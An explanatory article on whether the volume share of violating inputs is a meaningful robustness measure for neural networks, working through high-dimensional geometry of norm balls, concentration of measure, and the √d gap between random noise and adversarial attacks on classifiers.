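# Is the volume of violating inputs a meaningful measure of neural-network robustness in high dimensions?

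## What does a violation rate measure?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input, and returns another list, the output. The dimension, d, is the length of the input list. The ACAS Xu networks, which steer aircraft away from collisions and are a standard test case, take 5 numbers describing two aircraft. A classifier for the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection takes 3,072 numbers, and one for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528. A classifier outputs one score for each possible answer and chooses the answer with the highest score.

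Neural networks that do well on test data can still fail on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they get right. Neural-network verification tries to find such failures or prove that there are none. Quantitative verification, a newer branch of the field, tries to compute the violation rate, which is the share of possible inputs that make the network break a stated rule. This rate is fairly easy to interpret for a network with five inputs, but its meaning is much less clear for one with thousands.

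### Properties and the yes-or-no question

A property is a rule with two parts, an input region and a set of acceptable outputs. It holds if every input in the region leads to an acceptable output. For example, one ACAS Xu property applies when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and it holds if the score for "clear of conflict" is never the highest of the five.

Most verification tools answer yes or no to whether a property holds, and a single violating input, however isolated, is enough for a no. Under the rules of the field's annual contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers check each submitted counterexample by running the network on it.

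Even deciding whether any violating input exists is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Rounding the network's arithmetic to a few bits does not help, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026).

### Balls, margins and attacks

For image networks, the input region is usually a small norm ball of radius ε around one real picture. The ℓ∞ ball contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε, so it is a box (a square in two dimensions, a cube in three). The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares) to ε, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The usual property is that the network gives the right class everywhere in the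 ball. A network that satisfies it has worst-case robustness there, which researchers also call adversarial robustness when the ball is small and centred on a data point.

The margin turns this into a single number per input. For a classifier it is the score of the right class minus the best score among the others:

m(x) = z_c(x) − max over i ≠ c of z_i(x)

Here z_i(x) is the score of class i and c is the right class. Ties aside, the property holds where m is positive and fails where it is negative. Margins also work beyond classifiers, because one extra layer at the end of a network can turn other output requirements into a margin, as Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*.

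A region with only two coordinates can be pictured as a map, with the margin as the height of the ground above sea level. The original image is on dry land in the middle. Every point under water is a violation, and a violation that someone reaches by deliberately making a small change to the image is an adversarial example. An attack searches downhill until it reaches water. Yes-or-no verification determines whether there is any water on the map, and the violation rate is the fraction of the map under water.

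*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, writes an attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the change, no larger than the radius, that maximises the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, computes how the loss changes with each input coordinate, takes a small step in the direction that raises it, moves back to the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks. A successful attack proves that the property fails, because it produces a counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the property holds, because the search may have got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

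### From "whether" to "how much"

Suppose two networks both fail the yes-or-no check. One may have a single puddle and the other may be mostly flooded, and the verdict is the same for both. This is the complaint with which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, begin. Their remedy is to count all the violating inputs in the region and divide by the number of inputs there. For continuous inputs, where both numbers are infinite, volume takes the place of the count:

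V = vol{x in R : the property fails at x} / vol(R)

where R is the input region. A second reading of the same formula matters more for what follows. If somebody draws an input from R at random, with every part of R equally likely in proportion to its volume, then V is exactly the probability that the draw violates the property. A demand can also name a tolerated share: *PREMAP* (2024) treats as a quantitative property the requirement that acceptable inputs fill at least a proportion p of the region's volume, which amounts to V ≤ 1 − p.

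Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) had already defined a more general measure in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They integrate an "input model" over the violating set. The input model can be any probability distribution over the inputs of interest. When it is the uniform distribution on a norm ball, the integral is V.

V = 0 exactly when no input in the region R has a negative margin, so a proof that V = 0 is as good as a classical proof. This is because the margin of a standard network is a continuous function. If it is negative at some input, it is also negative in a small neighbourhood of that input, and the part of the neighbourhood inside R has positive volume, even at the corner of a box. The difficulty arises when V is small but positive.

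### A worked example

Marzari and colleagues illustrate exact counting with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the property that the output is at least 0. Their algorithm calls a yes-or-no verifier twice on a box of inputs, to check whether it contains a violation and whether it contains an acceptable input. If either answer is no, the inputs in the box are all acceptable or all violations, so its contribution to the count is known. If both answers are yes, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half.

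With a grid of step 0.01 the square has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which the example reports 8,951 as violations. Three cuts reproduce that figure:

| Box | Kind | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Right half of the square | all violating | 5,151 |
| Upper half of what remains | all violating | 2,550 |
| Right half of what then remains | all violating | 1,250 |
| Last box, in the lower left corner | all acceptable | 1,250 |

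The three violating boxes add up to 8,951, and 8,951 / 10,201 is 87.7%.

The raw count depends on the grid, so counts from different grids are comparable only as ratios. At a step of 0.001 the same picture has 877,001 violations instead of 8,951, about a hundred times as many for the same network. The ratio barely changes, going from 87.75% to 87.52% and, at a step of 0.0001, to 87.50%, which approaches the true area of the violating part, 7/8. With more coordinates the raw count becomes absurdly large, since the number of points in a grid of step 0.01 on a unit box with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions has more than 6,000 digits.

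The tree of cuts in the example is an illustration and does not match the small network that the paper draws. That network has two hidden units, 5x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 3x₂, each replaced by zero when negative, and its output is minus the first plus three times the second. Working through the cases by hand shows that the output is negative exactly when x₂ < 0.8x₁. This region is a triangle with area 0.4, so V is 40% (4,080 of the 10,201 grid points).

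The mismatch doesn't matter for the definition. The triangle is the more instructive case because its sloping edge never lines up with the sides of a box. The algorithm therefore has to keep cutting along that edge until it reaches single grid points, calling the verifier again at each cut.

Marzari and colleagues proved that exactly counting the violating inputs on a grid is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions, along with counting the ways to make a logical formula true. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most researchers expect that none exists.

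### What the rate is supposed to be good for

Marzari and colleagues, who also offer a randomised approximation called CountingProVe, claim several uses for the number. It can rank models that all fail the yes-or-no check, so that an engineer can pick the safest. It can guide training, for instance as a quantity to push down. And it can serve as an estimate of the probability that the network commits an unsafe action. (If the method also lists the violating inputs, a system could block them or add them to the training data, but that takes the violating set itself and not just its size.)

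The last of the claimed uses assumes that inputs arrive uniformly, which the others can partly do without. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that their count, which gives every input the same weight, "implicitly assumes a uniform distribution". They leave other weightings to future work.

The two-input network with the triangle shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose x₁ is a day's lowest temperature and x₂ its highest, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then x₂ is never below x₁, so no real input falls in the violating triangle and the network never errs in use, even though V is 40%. If x₁ is instead the highest temperature and x₂ the lowest, V is still 40%, but real inputs fall in the other half of the square. If they are spread evenly over that half, 80% of them are violations.

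If no part of the region is more than K times as likely in practice as under the uniform distribution, the true probability of error is at most K × V, because the violating set has probability V under the uniform distribution. In the temperature example, K is 2, and the probability of error after the swap reaches the bound of 80%. A small V therefore means a small probability of error in practice when K is known and modest. Without such a K, V does not limit the probability of error unless V is zero.

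Violation rates are slightly more reliable for ranking two networks, since only the order has to be right, but the order can also be wrong. A network that violates the property on 10% of the input space, all in a region that contains no real inputs, is safer in use than one that violates it on 1%, in the region where real inputs cluster. Whether violations are usually this uneven is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between an aircraft controller and an image classifier.

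### From counting to "probabilistic robustness"

Counting violating inputs began with binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose units switch between two values. Baluta and colleagues used such networks with inputs made of bits, so the number of inputs is finite and a norm ball is the set of inputs that differ from a given one in at most k bits. Their tool, NPAQ, translates the network and the property into one logical formula, then uses a program that approximately counts the formula's solutions, with a guaranteed error factor at a chosen confidence. On 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within 24 hours each.

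They found, a little surprisingly, that networks given either of two kinds of adversarial training, a defence that trains on adversarial examples, were less robust by the count than the undefended network. More recently, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports counts with machine-checkable certificates for 86% of its queries, compared with 4% for the earlier method.

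However, binarizing an ordinary network does not in general preserve its violations, so results on the binarized copy do not transfer. Marzari and colleagues gave this as their reason for defining the problem on general networks. In a sequel, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) asked where the acceptable inputs are, as well as how many there are. A preimage is the set of inputs that a network maps to a given set of outputs, and V is the volume of one such preimage divided by the volume of the region.

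The name most often used for these ideas today, "probabilistic robustness", has a different origin. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) proposed it in *Robustness of Neural Networks* for settings without an attacker. Their definition draws pairs of inputs from the distribution that the network meets in the real world. It requires that, for pairs that lie close together, the outputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − ε (their ε is a tolerated probability, not a radius). This probability depends on the input distribution rather than on volume. They concede that the distribution will usually be unknown, and in that case they suggest using a standard one.

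Since then, "probabilistic robustness" has increasingly been defined over a norm ball. Zhao's (2025) guide, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it for a single input as the probability that the prediction survives a random perturbation within a given radius, and sums up the question as "the proportion of AEs in the given perturbation norm-ball", where AEs are adversarial examples. That probability equals 1 − V when the perturbations are uniform, but is a different quantity under other distributions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of safe behaviour when the noise on each input is Gaussian, so that small disturbances count for more than large ones and disturbances have no maximum size. Two published figures for one network's probabilistic robustness can therefore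 differ without either being wrong, so readers need to know the distribution as well as the percentage.

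## Where does the volume of a high-dimensional box or ball lie?

The violation rate V is the probability that a uniformly drawn input breaks the property, so interpreting it requires some idea of what such inputs look like. In a high-dimensional box they are all very much alike, and a sketch on paper is misleading. If x is the change to the original image, the ℓ∞ ball is the box of all x whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. Drawing uniformly from this box means choosing each of the d coordinates independently and uniformly from that range. (This ignores the limits of the pixel scale, which cut off part of the box where the image is very dark or very bright.) Most of the results below follow from adding up d independent numbers.

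### The outer shell

Shrinking a d-dimensional shape by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by 0.99^d, so the outer 1% shell holds 1 − 0.99^d of the volume. That share is 4.9% with 5 inputs, all but about 4 parts in 10^14 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, and all but about 1 part in 10^657 with 150,528 inputs. The derivation, given in the University of Houston's *Introduction to High Dimensional Data*, works for any shape, including ℓ2 balls and boxes.

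Being near the surface means different things in the two shapes, though. In an ℓ2 ball, it means that the length of the whole change is close to the radius, and the average shortfall is only about 1/d of the radius. In a box, it means that at least one coordinate is within 1% of its limit. A typical draw from the CIFAR-10 box has about 31 such coordinates, while the other 3,041 can be anywhere else in their range. Nearly every random point is therefore near some face of the box, so we learn little about a point from knowing that it is near one.

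### Distance from the centre

The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the box has radius ε and touches the middle of every face. Its share of the box is

π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial (Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2 when d is even). The mathematician Keith Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, gets the volume of the ball by integrating the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2) over all of space in two ways. Coordinate by coordinate, the integral is (√(2π))^d. Shell by shell outwards from the centre, it is the volume of the unit ball times 2^(d/2) Γ(d/2 + 1). Setting the two equal gives the volume, and dividing by the 2^d of the surrounding cube gives the share.

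A ball inscribed in a d-dimensional cube fills 78.5% of the cube's volume at d = 2, 16.4% at d = 5 and 0.25% at d = 10. The fraction falls to about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ at d = 3,072 and about 10⁻³⁴²⁰⁰⁰ at d = 150,528.

A point is inside the ball of radius ε if the squares of its coordinates add up to at most ε². The square of a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε averages ε²/3, so the average sum is ε² with three coordinates and grows by ε²/3 with each additional one.

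The same average gives the typical length of a random change. The squared length averages dε²/3, so the length is close to

ε√(d/3)

A square colour image n pixels wide has d = 3n² inputs, so the typical length is εn. At ε = 8/255, a common radius for images, the typical length is 1.00 for CIFAR-10 (32 pixels wide) and 7.03 for an image 224 pixels wide.

The lengths of random changes vary little around this value. *High-dimensional limit theorems for random vectors in ℓₚⁿ-balls* (Kabluchko, Prochno and Thäle, 2017) proves a general result which implies that the length of a uniform random point in a box is nearly normally distributed, with a relative spread of 1/√(5d). This spread is about 20% at d = 5, 0.8% at d = 3,072 and 0.1% at d = 150,528. The absolute spread is ε/√15 in every dimension, or 0.008 at ε = 8/255. A uniform draw from the CIFAR-10 box therefore almost always has a length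 between 0.98 and 1.03, although the box also contains the unchanged image, at length 0, and corners at length 1.74.

### The corners

Textbooks and lecturers often say that the volume of a high-dimensional cube is in its corners. Keith Ball wrote that it "tends to lie in its corners", meaning that it is not in the middle of the faces. Slides for a UMass Amherst course included the line "Almost all the volume of the unit cube falls in its corners", but in later UMass Amherst slides the line ends with "far away from the origin" instead.

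The later wording is better because a random point is not near a corner. In each coordinate, the gap between x and the nearest corner is ε − |xᵢ|, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and ε, as |xᵢ| is. The distance to the nearest corner therefore has the same distribution as the distance to the centre, and both are close to ε√(d/3).

The phrase probably comes from the two-dimensional picture, where removing the inscribed disc from a square leaves four small corner pieces. In thousands of dimensions, removing the inscribed ball leaves almost the whole box, and most of what remains is about as far from the nearest corner as from the center.

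A box has 2^d corners, which is 32 at d = 5 and about 10^925 at d = 3,072. An attacker typically aims for one of them, the corner where every colour value moves by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. A random point is between 0 and 2ε away from that corner in each coordinate, so its distance from the corner is about 2ε√(d/3). The unchanged image is closer, at a distance of ε√d.

| Distance, in multiples of ε | d = 5 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
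|---|---|---|---|
| Random point to the centre | 1.3 | 32 | 224 |
| Random point to its nearest corner | 1.3 | 32 | 224 |
| Centre to any corner | 2.2 | 55 | 388 |
| Random point to one given corner | 2.6 | 64 | 448 |

Counting signs also shows this. Each coordinate of a random point is equally likely to move towards the chosen corner or away from it, independently of the others. For CIFAR-10, about 1,536 of the 3,072 coordinates move towards the corner, with a standard deviation of 28, and the chance that at least 60% do is less than 1 in 10^26.

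Attacks end up near the corners of the ℓ∞ ball. In *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 inside an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.031. The corners of this ball are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.72 from its center, and a random point in it is at about 0.99. PGD's perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 1.4 on an undefended network and 1.64 on a network trained against ℓ2 attacks.

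### Movement along one direction

How far does a random change move the image in one particular direction? Let w be a fixed list of d weights, for instance the rates at which the margin responds to each input. The movement along w is the weighted sum

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each coordinate has mean zero and variance ε²/3, and variances of independent terms add up, so the sum has standard deviation

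ε‖w‖₂ / √3

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. By the central limit theorem the sum is nearly normal when d is large and no few weights dominate. If all the weight sits on one coordinate the standard deviation is the same, but the distribution is flat between two limits and not bell-shaped at all.

There is also a bound that holds for any weights and any d. Keith Ball gives an inequality for points drawn uniformly from a cube. Rescaled to this box, it shows that the sum lies more than k standard deviations from zero with probability at most 2e^(−k²/2). For six standard deviations, the bound is 3 in 10^8, whether there are five inputs or 150,528.

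The standard deviation does not depend on the dimension. For a w of length 1 and ε = 8/255 it is always 0.018, while the typical length of the whole change grows from 0.04 at d = 5 to 1.00 and 7.03 at the two larger dimensions. A random change to a large image is long, but it is spread over so many directions that hardly any of its length falls along one chosen in advance. As a result, random noise must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest deliberate change to cross the class boundary, as *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows for nearly flat boundaries.

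An ℓ2 ball behaves in the same way. Keith Ball takes a ball of volume 1, whose radius grows roughly like √(d/(2πe)), and finds that in high dimension about 96% of its volume lies within 1/2 of any given flat slice through the centre. The shell calculation shows that most of the volume is also near the surface. A point can be close to each of d perpendicular slices and still be far from the centre, because its squared distance from the centre is the sum of its d squared distances to those slices.

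### Concentration of measure

So far the directions have been straight and fixed in advance. Concentration of measure is the much more general fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost all the volume lies close to any set that holds at least half of it, whatever the shape of that set. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, define it with a concentration function, which can be written as

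α(t) = sup { 1 − μ(A_t) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }

Here μ(A) is the share of the volume that the set A holds, A_t is A together with everything within distance t of it, and sup means the largest value over all possible sets A. So α(t) is the largest share of the volume that can lie farther than t from a set holding at least half the volume. The space is concentrated if α(t) is tiny even when t is small compared with the size of the space.

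The classic example is the surface of a ball of radius 1, where α(t) is at most about e^(−dt²/2). For t = 0.1, this bound is 0.975 at d = 5, which is useless because α(t) never exceeds 1/2. The bound falls to 2 in 10^7 at d = 3,072 and to about 10^−327 at d = 150,528. Opposite points on the surface are a distance 2 apart in all three cases.

Widening a hemisphere by 0.1 adds a band beyond the equator. In high dimension, this band contains almost every point of the other hemisphere, because a typical point's coordinate along the axis is only about 1/√d in size. It is harder to show that no other set of the same size grows less when widened. This result is an isoperimetric inequality.

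Keith Ball also gives an equivalent version about functions. If a quantity changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, its values at opposite points on the surface of the unit ball can differ by as much as 2. But when d = 3,072, it is within 0.1 of its median on all but about 4 in 10^7 of the surface. The nearly constant length of random changes in a box is the same phenomenon, since moving a point changes its length by at most the distance moved.

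The volume of a box is also concentrated. For a flat plane through the centre of the CIFAR-10 box, with weights all of similar size, the normal approximation puts only about 1 in 60 million of the box's volume more than 0.1 beyond the plane. But these are theorems about volume, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are far more tightly localised than such theories assume. Zhilin Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats concentration as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

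### Two balls that hardly meet

The typical length also determines how much of an ℓ∞ ball lies inside an ℓ2 ball around the same image. Almost every point of the box has length close to ε√(d/3), so an ℓ2 ball with a radius clearly below that misses almost all of the box's volume, and one with a radius clearly above it contains almost all. Kabluchko and colleagues prove that, as d grows with the ratio of the ℓ2 radius to ε√(d/3) held fixed, the fraction of the box's volume inside the ℓ2 ball tends to 0 if the ratio is below 1, to one half if it equals 1, and to 1 if it is above 1.

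For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, raising the ℓ2 radius from 0.98 to 1.03 increases the fraction of the box's volume inside the ℓ2 ball from about 0.2% to more than 99.9%. Even at a radius of 1.03, the ball does not reach the box's corners.

An ℓ∞ box and an ℓ2 ball of equal volume barely overlap in high dimensions. The ball's radius is about 0.48ε√d, which is less than the typical distance of a random point in the box from its center, about 0.58ε√d. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, these are 0.84 and 1.00. A square and a disc of equal area share 91% of their area, and the shared fraction falls to 73% at d = 5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded numbers, it is below 2 in 10^26 at d = 3,072 and below 1 in 10^1284 at d = 150,528.

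The box and the ℓ2 ball of equal volume barely overlap. A typical point of the box is too far from the center to lie in the ball, and a typical point of the ball exceeds the box's limit in about 120 of its 3,072 coordinates. This is because each coordinate has a 96% chance of staying within the limit, which is Ball's figure.

Araujo and colleagues had proved the equal-volume case for a machine-learning audience. Their proof uses 2ε²/3 for the mean square of a coordinate instead of the correct ε²/3, so their published bounds for image datasets are too strong, but the conclusion still holds after the correction. *Large deviations and the asymptotic geometry of Lorentz balls* (2026) establishes the same kind of threshold for a wider family of shapes that includes the ℓₚ balls with finite p, and shows that below the threshold the shared volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

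A region with a vanishing share of the volume can still contain most of the adversarial examples an attack finds. Araujo and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the shortest change that fools the network. On an undefended network, 70% of the adversarial examples it found were in the region the two balls share, because the successful changes were short and the balls overlap around the centre. After adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, 29% were in that region.

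## How can almost no inputs violate a property while an attacker still finds one?

The simplest classifier that behaves this way is one whose margin changes at a constant rate in every input coordinate. Suppose the margin at the original image is m, a positive number, and the change to the image is x. The margin then becomes

m + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where the weights w are the same everywhere. The violating inputs are all the inputs on the far side of one flat boundary, so this is the half-space model. Real networks are more complicated, and how well the model fits them is a separate matter, but here both the attacker's best result and the violation rate follow from a few lines of algebra.

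### The best attack and the random draw

In an ℓ∞ box the coordinates do not limit one another. An attacker who wants to lower the margin as far as possible can therefore treat them one at a time, setting xᵢ to −ε where wᵢ is positive and to ε where it is negative. Each coordinate lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, and together they lower it by

ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. No other point in the box does better, so the attacker wins once ε‖w‖₁ exceeds m. The smallest box that reaches the boundary has radius m/‖w‖₁.

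A uniform draw from the box lowers the margin by some random amount S, and V is the probability that S is at least m. Hoeffding's inequality limits this probability. For any positive number λ, S reaches m exactly when e^(λS) reaches e^(λm). A positive quantity can't reach a level more often than its average divided by that level, so

V ≤ e^(−λm) × (average of e^(λS))

S is a sum of d independent terms, so e^(λS) is a product of d independent factors, and its average is the product of their averages. Term i has mean zero and stays between −c and c, where c = ε|wᵢ|. The exponential curve lies below the straight line that joins its values at −c and c, so the factor's average is at most (e^(λc) + e^(−λc))/2. Comparing power series term by term shows that this is at most e^(λ²c²/2). Multiplying the d factors gives

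V ≤ exp(−λm + λ²ε²‖w‖₂²/2)

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = m/(ε²‖w‖₂²), which gives

V ≤ exp(−m² / (2ε²‖w‖₂²))

An attacker can change the output by an amount that depends on ‖w‖₁, while a random draw typically changes it by an amount that depends on ‖w‖₂. When many weights have a similar size, ‖w‖₁ is much larger than ‖w‖₂, so the attacker can cross a boundary that random draws almost never reach.

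### An example with equal weights

If every weight is 1 and m is half of the worst-case shift, then m = εd/2 and Hoeffding's bound is e^(−d/8). An attacker who moves every coordinate in the right direction still needs to go only a little over half of the allowed distance.

With five inputs the bound is 54%, which is not much use, but the exact rate is easy to find. Rescale each coordinate so that 0 is the attacker's choice and 1 is the opposite limit. The property fails when the five rescaled numbers add up to at most 1.25, and the share of the unit cube where this happens is

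(1.25⁵ − 5 × 0.25⁵) / 120 ≈ 2.5%

The first term is the corner that the boundary cuts off, and the second removes five small tips that stick out of the cube.

With 3,072 inputs the bound is e^(−384), or about 10^−167. The true rate is lower, about 10^−547, because Hoeffding's bound also holds for coordinates that always sit at one limit or the other, whereas uniform coordinates mostly fall in between.

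| Inputs (d) | Violation rate | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 88% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 78% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 29% |
| 3,072 | about 10^−547 | about 10^−167 |
| 150,528 | about 10^−26,717 | about 10^−8,172 |

The attack succeeds every time in every row.

A tiny share of the box can still contain an enormous number of images. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and ε is 8 grey levels, each of the 3,072 values can take 17 levels, so the box holds 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. Any image that moves every value by 4 to 8 levels in the attacker's direction violates the property, except the one that moves every value by exactly 4, which lands on the boundary. That gives about 5^3072 violating images, or 10^2147. Many more combine large steps in the attacker's direction with small steps or steps in the wrong direction.

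Nobody would find one of these violating inputs by chance. *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) gives a rule of thumb that estimating a probability of about 10^−k to within 10% by plain sampling takes more than 10^(k+2) samples. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) infers that the adversarial volume near an image must be very small, because otherwise a few samples of random noise would produce an adversarial example. That inference is sound, but it concerns how often random inputs fail, which in the example doesn't affect how hard an attacker has to work.

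The attacker can get some directions wrong and still succeed. If the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε and gets a share p of the directions right, the margin falls by (2p − 1)εd, so any p above 75% is enough. For CIFAR-10, a random draw almost never gets even 60% right. The attacker gets them all right by computing a single gradient, which for this classifier is w.

A typical random change is long enough to reach a violation. For CIFAR-10, its Euclidean length is about 32ε, while the nearest violation is at distance m/‖w‖₂ = ε√d/2, or about 28ε.

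### The √d gap

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is largest, at √d, when all weights have the same size, as in the example, and smallest, at 1, when only one weight is nonzero. If m is again half the worst-case shift, Hoeffding's bound is exp(−(‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)²/8), so the squared ratio replaces d. When the weights are independent normal draws, the squared ratio is about 0.64d, and the bound for CIFAR-10 rises from 10^−167 to 10^−106, which is still negligible.

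For linear classifiers and Euclidean distance, the gap doesn't depend on the weights. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that random noise must be longer than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √d to change the classification, because only a small part of a random change falls along any one direction.

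Their running example also uses a classifier that sums all the pixels. Each image shows a single line on a plain background. Every pixel is brighter by a small constant a when the line is vertical, and darker by a when it is horizontal. The classifier never makes a mistake on these images, yet an attacker can flip its answer by darkening each pixel of a vertical-line image by a, which the eye hardly notices if a is small. Random noise of the same length typically moves the image only about 1/√d of the distance to the decision boundary. The classifier has learned a real difference in brightness between the classes, but a person would use the direction of the line.

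Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to noise drawn uniformly from any ℓp ball. They compared the smallest radius at which a chosen share of the noisy inputs gets the wrong class with the smallest radius at which an attacker succeeds. For a linear classifier, the ratio of the two is

d^(1/p) × ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂

up to constants that depend only on the chosen share. Here p′ is the number that satisfies 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, so p′ is 2 for the ℓ2 ball and 1 for the ℓ∞ box. Putting p = 2 gives √d for any weights, and p = ∞ gives ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the ratio from the worked example. If w points in a random direction, the ℓ∞ factor is close to 0.8√d, which is about 44 for CIFAR-10 and 310 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

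The gap disappears in the ℓ∞ box when w uses a single coordinate. All the other inputs are then irrelevant, the problem is one-dimensional whatever d is, and the factor is 1. With the margin at half the worst-case shift, V is 25% even for an image with 150,528 inputs, as in the first row of the table. So a high input dimension does not by itself make V tiny. The margin also has to depend on many inputs at once. (The same single-coordinate classifier has a gap of order d in an ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, because a random point of that ball moves each coordinate by only about 1/d of the radius.)

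The √d gap is a ratio, so it could widen because noise becomes more harmless or because attacks become easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the second possibility by shrinking high-resolution images to several sizes, which changed d but kept the content the same. On all the architectures they tried, including some built for robustness, attacks needed less distortion at higher resolution to reach a fixed success rate. They leave open whether this is due to the geometry and the data or to the design of the networks.

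### An attacker with only a few directions

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines semi-random noise, a middle case between random noise and an unrestricted attack. First, k directions in input space are chosen at random, and then the attacker may use any combination of only those directions. With k = 1 this is random noise, and with k = d, the input dimension, it is an unrestricted attack.

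In the half-space model the attacker can use only the part of w that lies within the k directions. On average this part has k/d of the squared length of w, and so about √(k/d) of its length. The attacker therefore needs a change about

√(d/k)

times as long as the shortest one. If k is 1% of d, the factor is 10. For a 224 by 224 colour image it is 388 at k = 1, 123 at k = 10 and 10 at k = 1,505. The estimate is rough for very small k, but once k is 250 or more the squared length is, with high probability, between 0.8 and 1.3 times the predicted one.

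The 2016 paper checked the formula on LeNet, a small early network, with handwritten digits (MNIST) and with CIFAR-10, and on the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 with ImageNet photographs. On 1,000 images for each of these four pairs of network and dataset, the average length the attack needed was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction, even when k was a hundredth of d. In one illustration, three kinds of change each switched VGG-F's answer for a picture of a cauliflower to "artichoke". The random noise was plainly visible, the semi-random change with k = 10 was much less visible, and the unrestricted attack was fainter still.

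They also built a less random version, in which the attacker could only add copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random places and sizes. With about one direction to work with for every 228 input dimensions, the attacker still changed the label, and the altered picture looked the same as the original.

### When is a boundary flat enough?

A deep network's boundary is not a plane, so these results need a condition under which it behaves like one. Franceschi and colleagues call theirs "locally approximately flat". Their definition uses the plane that touches the boundary at its closest point to the image, a distance D away. Two planes parallel to it lie γD closer to the image and γD farther away, where γ is a small fraction. The boundary is locally approximately flat if, within a given radius of the image, every point on the image's side of the nearer plane has the image's class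 and every point beyond the farther plane has a different class. The boundary can take any shape between the two planes. If the condition holds, the formula for linear classifiers carries over, with the gradient at the closest boundary point in place of w and the constants scaled by 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

The flatness condition is demanding because it must hold over a radius at least as large as the noise that typically crosses the boundary. For ℓ2 noise, that is roughly √d times the distance D to the boundary. Noise of that length moves mostly parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from the flat plane by about (√d × D)²/2R, which is small compared with D only if R is well above dD/2. For CIFAR-10, dD/2 is 1,536D.

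The condition in the 2016 paper has the same form. It requires the radius of curvature of the boundary between two classes to be at least 5d/k times the distance to it. Fawzi and colleagues estimated from two-dimensional cross-sections that this holds when k is about a thousandth of d, or about 150 directions for an ImageNet picture. A single random direction would need a boundary 150 times flatter, so the cross-sections support the semi-random result much better than they support the claim about pure noise. They also show sharp bends where the boundaries of two different classes meet, which the condition does not cover because it treats each pair of classes separately.

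Tests with actual noise are more direct evidence. Franceschi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For each ℓp ball, they searched for the radius at which the classifier mislabeled 1.5% of the noisy images. After they fitted one constant (0.72), their formula matched the measurements for every p. The formula also matched, with the same constant, for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet pictures. For VGG-19 they had to estimate the distance to the boundary with an attack, which can only overestimate it.

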